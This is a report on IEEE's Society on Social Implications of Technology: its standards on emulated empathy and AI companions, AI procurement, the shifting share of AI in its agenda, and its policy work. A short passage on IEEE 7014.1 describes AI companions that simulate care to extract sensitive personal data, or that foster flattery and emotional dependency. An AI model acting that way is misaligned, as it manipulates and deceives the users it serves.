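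The ballot opened in autumn 2023. In October the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee (2023) recorded 51 people on the roll, half of whom had voted with two weeks to go. At least 39 had to vote. If exactly 39 voted and none abstained, 30 approvals would have been enough. By comparison, the IEEE 802 ballot had 180 members.

By mid-November the group had received 263 "must be satisfied" comments, according to the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee (2023). Of these, 172 were editorial, 64 were technical and 27 were general. The Standards Board approved IEEE 7014 on 20 May 2024, and the text is free to download (IEEE, 2024). The working group has been inactive since publication.

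By the time of that approval, IEEE had authorised an extension, IEEE 7014.1. Andrew McStay, the Bangor University professor who chaired the new group, told IEEE in 2024 that the original standard dealt with narrow tools, such as those that read emotion from faces. The extension covers general-purpose AI that people use as a companion, assistant or adviser.

McStay distinguishes weak empathy, which is observing a person and responding appropriately, from strong empathy, which also involves shared feeling and a sense of moral duty. On this view, machines have only weak empathy. It can be useful, but people may mistake it for strong empathy, and companies may exploit the mistake. McStay's example is an AI that simulates care to extract sensitive personal data.

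IEEE 7014.1 is a "recommended practice", which means it sets out what developers should do rather than what they must do to comply. Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions* summarises the document's 29 recommendations, which cover emotional dependency, flattery, sexual interaction, the protection of children, and "ghostbots" that imitate the dead. They include telling users that they are talking to a machine, and designing for users' wellbeing rather than for time spent in the app. The advice on time could cost a company revenue, so it is a good test of whether developers will follow the document when it conflicts with their interests.

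About 70 people worked on 7014.1, which IEEE (2026) says was approved on 12 February 2026. A reseller's listing, mystandards.biz's *Standard IEEE 7014.1-2026* (2026), gives its publication date as that June.

### Who does the work

The SSIT Standards Committee is small. At its October 2023 meeting, 8 of its 14 voting members attended, enough for a quorum. In November only 6 of 13 came, so they could only share information. By February 2025, attendance had risen to 12 of 14 (Wishart, 2025, *IEEE SSIT Standards Committee Meeting #75 Minutes*).

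P3119, a standard for buying AI and automated decision systems, also came up at the October 2023 meeting. It is meant to help public bodies manage risks when they buy such systems for purposes like education, health and employment. Its working group wanted to test the draft in a "sandbox", a controlled trial with a real organisation. Gisele Waters, the group's chair, reported that organisations were enthusiastic about the idea but less ready to carry it out, and the group still had no partner.

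It later found one, and the project became IEEE 3119-2025, according to *What to Look Out For When Acquiring AI Systems*, Ground News' summary of an IEEE article. Still, if organisations hesitate to test a free draft with its authors available to help, they will probably hesitate to change how they buy software.

By August 2026 the committee had grown to 22 voting members, whose affiliations IEEE SSIT lists. Seven are unaffiliated or say they represent themselves, and several others work for small consultancies or universities. One member is from the children's rights charity 5Rights, one from the State of Texas and one from the defence company Northrop Grumman. The non-voting list includes one person from IBM and two from the State Grid Corporation of China. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft do not appear on either list. Their employees may still have joined working groups or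 ballots, which have separate rosters.

Relying on volunteers also limits where the committee can recruit. It meets at 20:30 UTC, which is 2 a.m. in India and 5:30 a.m. in Japan, making it harder to correct SSIT's shortage of Asian members. McStay saw a similar problem in the 7014.1 group and wanted IEEE to let people vote without attending calls. Money is also short. In 2023 SSIT had no budget for someone to help review proposals that involve ethics, and in early 2025 the committee was waiting to hear whether SSIT would give it $10,000.

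These numbers understate the committee's reach within IEEE. Two members, Deborah Hagar and Tyler Jaynes, sat on the 2025 IEEE SA Standards Board, which approves standards from every society. The committee also wants to share responsibility for other societies' projects, starting with P7999, on ethics oversight in organisations that use AI. This could bring its ideas to engineers who would never join SSIT.

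### Voluntary standards and the search for adopters

The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee justifies its work by appealing to neutrality. Its *Society on Social Implications of Technology Standards Committee* presents IEEE SA as a worldwide platform independent of government oversight and therefore of politics. That independence is valuable when governments disagree about AI, and anyone can propose a topic. But the platform is not independent of IEEE's leadership, as the withdrawal of the peace data project shows.

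Outside bodies can also give voluntary standards force. If a city requires bidders to follow IEEE 3119, any company that wants the contract must comply. Emotional AI Lab, which McStay's group worked with, argues that regulators and courts can cite 7014.1 as evidence of what reasonable design looks like, and notes that US states introduced dozens of chatbot bills in early 2026. Laws tend to be general, so a detailed standard written in advance could save lawmakers and judges a good deal of work.

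An obvious objection to SSIT's standards work is that it is slow. IEEE 7012 took almost eight years from project approval to approval of the standard, and IEEE 7014 took almost five. General-purpose chatbots spread while the 7014 group was still working, so the standard needed an extension before it was finished. The extension took less than two years, so SSIT can move faster when a group starts with an advanced draft and a narrow subject, though two years is still a long time in AI.

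Making companies follow the standards is harder. WiFi equipment has to meet networking standards to work with other companies' products, but a chatbot works just as well if its maker ignores 7014. Leading AI developers are also absent from the committee, which keeps them from weakening the standards there but leaves the committee with no one to argue for the standards inside those companies.

No company or public body seems to have announced that it has adopted IEEE 7012, 7014, 7014.1 or 3119. The best-documented efforts to encourage adoption concern 7012. Customer Commons, the non-profit behind it, lists speakers from Consumer Reports and the age-verification company Yoti at the January 2026 launch, but no companies that have agreed to accept people's terms. In May the standard's supporters held a workshop at a data protection conference, where they hoped to engage "potential deployers",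 according to CPDP's *IEEE 7012/ MyTerms in Practice*. IEEE SA has also set up a follow-up programme on the standard.

This is weak evidence of failure, since three of the four standards date from 2025 or 2026 and developers can use a free document without telling anyone. IEEE 7014 has been available for longer, since June 2024. In March 2024, before its release, the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee (2024) discussed promoting it to IEEE's corporate members and to governments, and considered a draft objective of measuring the impact of the committee's standards. The committee does not appear to have published any such measurements.

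## How far AI dominates SSIT's agenda

SSIT's president explains the society's purpose mainly in terms of AI, but AI does not dominate the society's work. About a quarter of SSIT's current standards projects are about AI, or a third if robots count as AI, and so are about a sixth of the posts on its website. No SSIT technical committee has AI in its name. However, AI's share of the standards work has grown since 2023, and five of the six projects SSIT started between December 2025 and March 2026 are about AI.

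### What SSIT's presidents have said

AI was on SSIT's agenda well before ChatGPT. In July 2016 the society organised a conference panel on whether engineers could program ethics into AI. Adamson wrote for IEEE SSIT that the panellists fully agreed on little except that the question oversimplified the problem. In 2018 AI was still one subject among many. Cunningham listed five technology areas for IEEE SSIT under the fourth pillar, and only one of them was "smart and autonomous systems", which ranged from smart homes to surgical robots.

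Andrews marked IEEE SSIT's fiftieth anniversary for the society in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He named loss of privacy, cyber-insecurity and social media manipulation as the newer concerns now in the headlines alongside the founders' worries, but did not mention AI.

Polavarapu treated the release as a turning point, writing in IEEE SSIT's *The Future Ain't What It Used to Be* (2025) that "we are on the cusp of a monumental change". He took no side on whether AI would soon match human intelligence. By December 2025 he was writing for IEEE SSIT that technological change, "particularly in artificial intelligence", called for "a much stronger and more visible effort" from the society.

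So far, this emphasis on AI has come from only one president, Polavarapu. IEEE SSIT carries short summaries of 20 messages from its presidents, the earliest from about 2019. Two are of Polavarapu's messages on AI. The other 18 cover subjects such as volunteering, schooling, digital privacy and cybersecurity, and none mentions AI. The full messages may say more about it, but AI was evidently not their main theme. Polavarapu's term runs to the end of 2026, and the president-elect, Kalyan Sen, may have other priorities.

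### AI's share of the standards projects

Standards projects are the easiest part of the agenda to count because each has an official title. The October 2023 schedule in the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting #59 Minutes* (2023) lists 17 working groups due to report over the following four months. Two of them, P7014 on emulated empathy and P3119 on buying AI systems, were about AI. Another, P7017, was about how people interact with robots.

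The metaverse, a term for shared virtual worlds, had as many projects as AI. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee backed a standard on the ethical design of metaverse systems (*IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 47 Minutes 20 October 2022*, 2022), and a companion project on educational metadata was under discussion in December 2022 (*IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 49 Minutes 15 December 2022*, 2023). At least three more of the 17 groups worked on sustainability, and others covered news, privacy, Indigenous data and neurotechnology. The minutes list the remaining five only by number. Even if all five were about AI, AI and robots together would account for eight of the 17.

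By 2025 the reporting schedule in the IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *Meeting Schedule* had 20 entries, four of which concerned AI. P3119 remained, and P7014.1 had replaced P7014. The P7999 series deals with ethics oversight in organisations that use AI. P7019, which IEEE SA (2024) listed in September 2024, links autonomous systems to Earth law, the idea that nature should have legal rights.

The projects approved since then lean much further towards AI. In December 2025, IEEE SA (2025) listed four for SSIT:

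- P2089.4, on AI systems that affect children
- P3923, on organisations' readiness for interaction between people and AI
- P7021, on the ethical use of AI in long-term climate projections
- P3925, on wearable devices that detect falls

P3953 followed on 12 February 2026. It covers the "safety, reliability, and explainable deployment" of conversational applications that use large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT. Since its title refers to applications rather than models, it should apply to a bank that builds a customer assistant on another company's model. P2089.4 is not limited to chatbots, and its title would also fit software that affects children who never use it, such as a system that helps a school allocate places.

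In March, IEEE SA (2026) added P7022, on trustworthy generative and agentic AI in businesses. The May list from IEEE SA (2026) had nothing from SSIT, and none of the four SSIT projects that IEEE SA (2026) listed for June to September has AI in its title. Their subjects include forensic technology, "digital humanism", and robots in homes and schools (P7027).

| Sample | Projects | About AI | About robots | Subject unclear |
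|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working groups on the October 2023 schedule | 17 | 2 (12%) | 1 | 5 |
| Working groups on the 2025 schedule | 20 | 4 (20%) | 1 | 6 |
| Projects approved December 2025 to September 2026 | 10 | 5 (50%) | 1 | 0 |
| Estimated current list | 26 | 7 (27%) | 2 | 6 |

The last row takes the 2025 schedule, removes four projects that have since become standards and adds the ten new ones. It leaves out any project that IEEE approved between the two samples, and it may include some that have lapsed. The project number P3923 is also in doubt, because IEEE's latest list gives it to an unrelated project on electric vehicles. The estimate still fits the society's own description of its Standards Committee, which has "more than 20 diverse projects" on subjects from personal privacy to environmental liability. But the committee's home page opens with a warning about intelligent and autonomous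 systems, so a visitor could easily think the whole programme was about AI.

AI takes up a growing share of SSIT's standards work, but SSIT does only a small part of IEEE's work on AI. The February 2026 list from IEEE SA (2026) includes two SSIT items, P3953 and the finished IEEE 7014.1, both about AI. It includes seven from the Computer Society's AI committee, one of them a standard for platforms that manage large language models. That committee also works on the social side of AI, and during 2026 it completed standards on how organisations should govern AI and on AI literacy.

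### Conferences, articles and lectures

SSIT's main conference, ISTAS, took "AI Evolution and Revolution" as its theme in 2025, but its emphasis was different in 2021. None of the six ISTAS 2021 sessions listed in IEEE SSIT's *Sitemap*, an index of the society's web pages, has AI in its title. Their subjects include neurotechnology, life science and espionage. In 2023 the society's conference news featured two panels on climate change.

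The society's ethics symposium has shifted less towards AI. IEEE SSIT's *IEEE Ethics Conferences* lists its themes as corporate social responsibility in 2021, global innovation in 2023, and emerging technologies and social justice in 2025. AI fits easily under the 2025 theme, but the organisers did not make it the event's focus.

Website tags give a rough count of articles by topic. In May 2026, IEEE SSIT had 729 posts under its main heading, of which 125 were tagged AI, 228 ethics and 76 environment. These numbers overlap because a post can have several tags, and editors apply them loosely. The announcement of this year's Ethics Week, for example, is tagged AI, environment and health. The totals also cover many years, so they cannot show a trend.

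"AI" appears in a larger share of recent titles in the sitemap's "Articles" section, which mixes magazine pieces with announcements. Two of the 43 entries (5 percent) from the 2021 article on emulated empathy to the notice for the November 2022 conference have "AI" in the title. From Polavarapu's message of March 2025 to the middle of 2026, 11 of the 66 entries (17 percent) do, and three of those 11 are about ISTAS 2025.

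That rise disappears if AI is defined more widely. The earlier group also has pieces on caring robots, self-driving vehicles, autonomous weapons and emulated empathy, which bring its total to eight of 43, or 19 percent. The later group gains only an article on a chatbot, which brings its total to 12 of 66, or 18 percent. SSIT's writers were already interested in machines that act on their own. The main change is that they now write about "AI" in general where they used to write about a particular robot or vehicle.

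SSIT's research journal also took up AI early. Several papers in its first issue, in March 2020, dealt with the ethical use of AI. Of the 112 articles the journal published from 2020 to 2023, 36 had AI as an index term, compared with 37 for ethics and 18 for law, according to *Celebrating the First Four Years of IEEE TTS*.

Newer articles may be moving further toward AI, but the six that IEEE SSIT featured in November 2026 are too few to establish a trend. Three of them dealt with AI or algorithms: one on designing AI for children, one on errors in military intelligence systems, and one arguing that governments would be unprepared for superintelligence if people stopped discussing it.

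Lectures are harder to compare, because SSIT does not seem to have published lists of its Distinguished Lecturers' topics for different years. Its webinars are a partial substitute. The first, advertised in IEEE SSIT's *AI Ethics*, was a talk on AI ethics by Francesca Rossi of IBM. Of the four later webinars in the sitemap, one was about AI, smart cities and the metaverse, and the others were about mobile networks, digital twins and technology for older people.

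### The work outside AI

SSIT's most distinctive recent standard, which is not about AI, sets out how to record the provenance of data about Indigenous peoples, including their lands, cultures and knowledge. A museum that puts an old collection online, for example, could use it to record which community the material came from. The IEEE SSIT Standards Committee's *IEEE SSIT SC Meeting 54 Minutes 18 May 2023* (2023) mention plans for regional webinars with Indigenous groups while the draft was under review. The standard came out in November 2025, and *IEEE Provenance*, from the Global Indigenous Data Alliance (GIDA), calls it the first international standard of its kind.

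SSIT also continues to work on climate. One group has been writing a standard for measuring and verifying cuts in greenhouse gases, and another covers sustainability in engineers' professional practice. SSIT still lists the Global Humanitarian Technology Conference and SusTech among its events.

AI is also entering these other subjects. P7021 covers both climate and AI, and P7019 is about AI and the natural world. Counting each project under only one subject therefore exaggerates the competition between AI and the rest. Competition for volunteers is more likely to be a problem. In October 2023 the group on sustainability in professional practice was trying to recruit members, and the greenhouse gas group had sent no report.

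### Why AI's share has grown

SSIT's presidents have pointed to two causes. Polavarapu cited the rapid spread of ChatGPT and similar systems, and Adamson described earlier demand from the rest of IEEE. In 2016 Adamson wrote that SSIT had studied such questions for four decades, "in an often lonely journey", and that other parts of IEEE were now asking for its expertise. He said self-driving cars had turned theoretical puzzles into practical ones, and he cited Volkswagen's settlement of about $15 billion for cheating on pollution tests as a reason for companies to take ethics more seriously. SSIT's standards work also followed activity elsewhere in IEEE, where the Global Initiative had begun producing projects on AI ethics.

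Other causes are plausible, but nobody at SSIT seems to have confirmed them. The standards committee depends on volunteers for its ideas. In slides from October 2024, committee member Luiken (2024) invited people to turn an "idea, research paper or practice" into an SSIT standard. An agenda made this way will follow volunteers' interests, which would explain why the metaverse matched AI in 2023 but appears in none of the ten newest projects' titles.

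SSIT may also emphasize AI to attract members. Polavarapu wrote in March 2025 that the moment was "ripe" for people who cared about AI's effects to join, and a small society that wants to grow has good reason to feature its most popular subject.

### The turn towards public policy

In his anniversary message, Andrews asked whether the social implications of technology had become "just another academic field" and whether SSIT should write position articles and policy briefs to influence governments. He also asked about creating a reader for undergraduates and holding special sessions on unintended consequences at ordinary technology conferences, and he invited members to reply.

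In a December 2025 message, Polavarapu gave what seems like a partial answer, asking members to spend the coming year forming alliances inside and outside IEEE, holding local "Technology and Society Forums", and taking part in public policy through IEEE-USA and its counterparts elsewhere.

On public policy, Andrews had asked whether SSIT should develop its own positions, while Polavarapu wants its members to work through bodies that already advise governments. Polavarapu's approach is more practical because those bodies have contacts, IEEE-USA has staff to support its volunteers, and SSIT cannot speak for IEEE as a whole. SSIT also wouldn't have to agree on a position. However, its views may get lost, because its members would be a few voices on committees that serve a much larger membership.

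Polavarapu also wants SSIT to give "unbiased, qualified advice". Such advice is useful for explaining what a chatbot can do or how a facial recognition system fails, but less useful to lawmakers deciding whether to ban something, because that decision depends on values as well as expertise.

### What SSIT had done by December 2026

The alliances have advanced furthest. SSIT coordinated the first IEEE Ethics Week, from 12 to 20 September 2026, with money from IEEE's Innovation Committee. IEEE SSIT's *Announcing IEEE Ethics Week 2026* (2026) invited every IEEE society to hold webinars, panels or conferences, and IEEE's president, Mary Ellen Randall, urged members to take part. IEEE (2026) listed Polavarapu as the speaker for a local kickoff event in the Washington and Baltimore area.

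The week followed the same pattern as the rest of the agenda. When Polavarapu announced it in March, IEEE SSIT introduced the message by describing the effects of generative AI on technology, research and publishing. The programme covered professional ethics, research ethics, the ethics of technology, education and public policy, but AI appeared by name only in the technology part, alongside quantum computing and brain-machine interfaces. One webinar on the IEEE SSIT calendar was about people's memories of working with Unger.

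SSIT also took part in events organised by others, including an IEEE summit on ethical AI in Budapest on 2 October. IEEE SSIT reported that Ruth Lewis, its vice president for standards, spoke on its behalf on 19 November at a symposium of Engineers Australia, a professional association outside IEEE.

There is less evidence of the local forums. SSIT's Silicon Valley chapter held a public meeting at Santa Clara University in February to follow up on ISTAS 2025, but SVEC's *Events for February 24, 2026* (2026), a local engineering calendar, did not advertise it as a Technology and Society Forum. Some of the local projects that SSIT funded in April may be closer to what Polavarapu had in mind, because IEEE SSIT's *2026 SSIT Funded Projects Announced* (2026) describes them as responses to a call for proposals on "Technology and Society".

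SSIT's public policy work has changed least. The policy part of Ethics Week aimed to show how ethical reasoning informs IEEE's existing positions, not to develop new ones. Members have published policy briefs under their own names, but SSIT does not appear to have issued a position on AI, or on any other technology, since Andrews asked whether it should.
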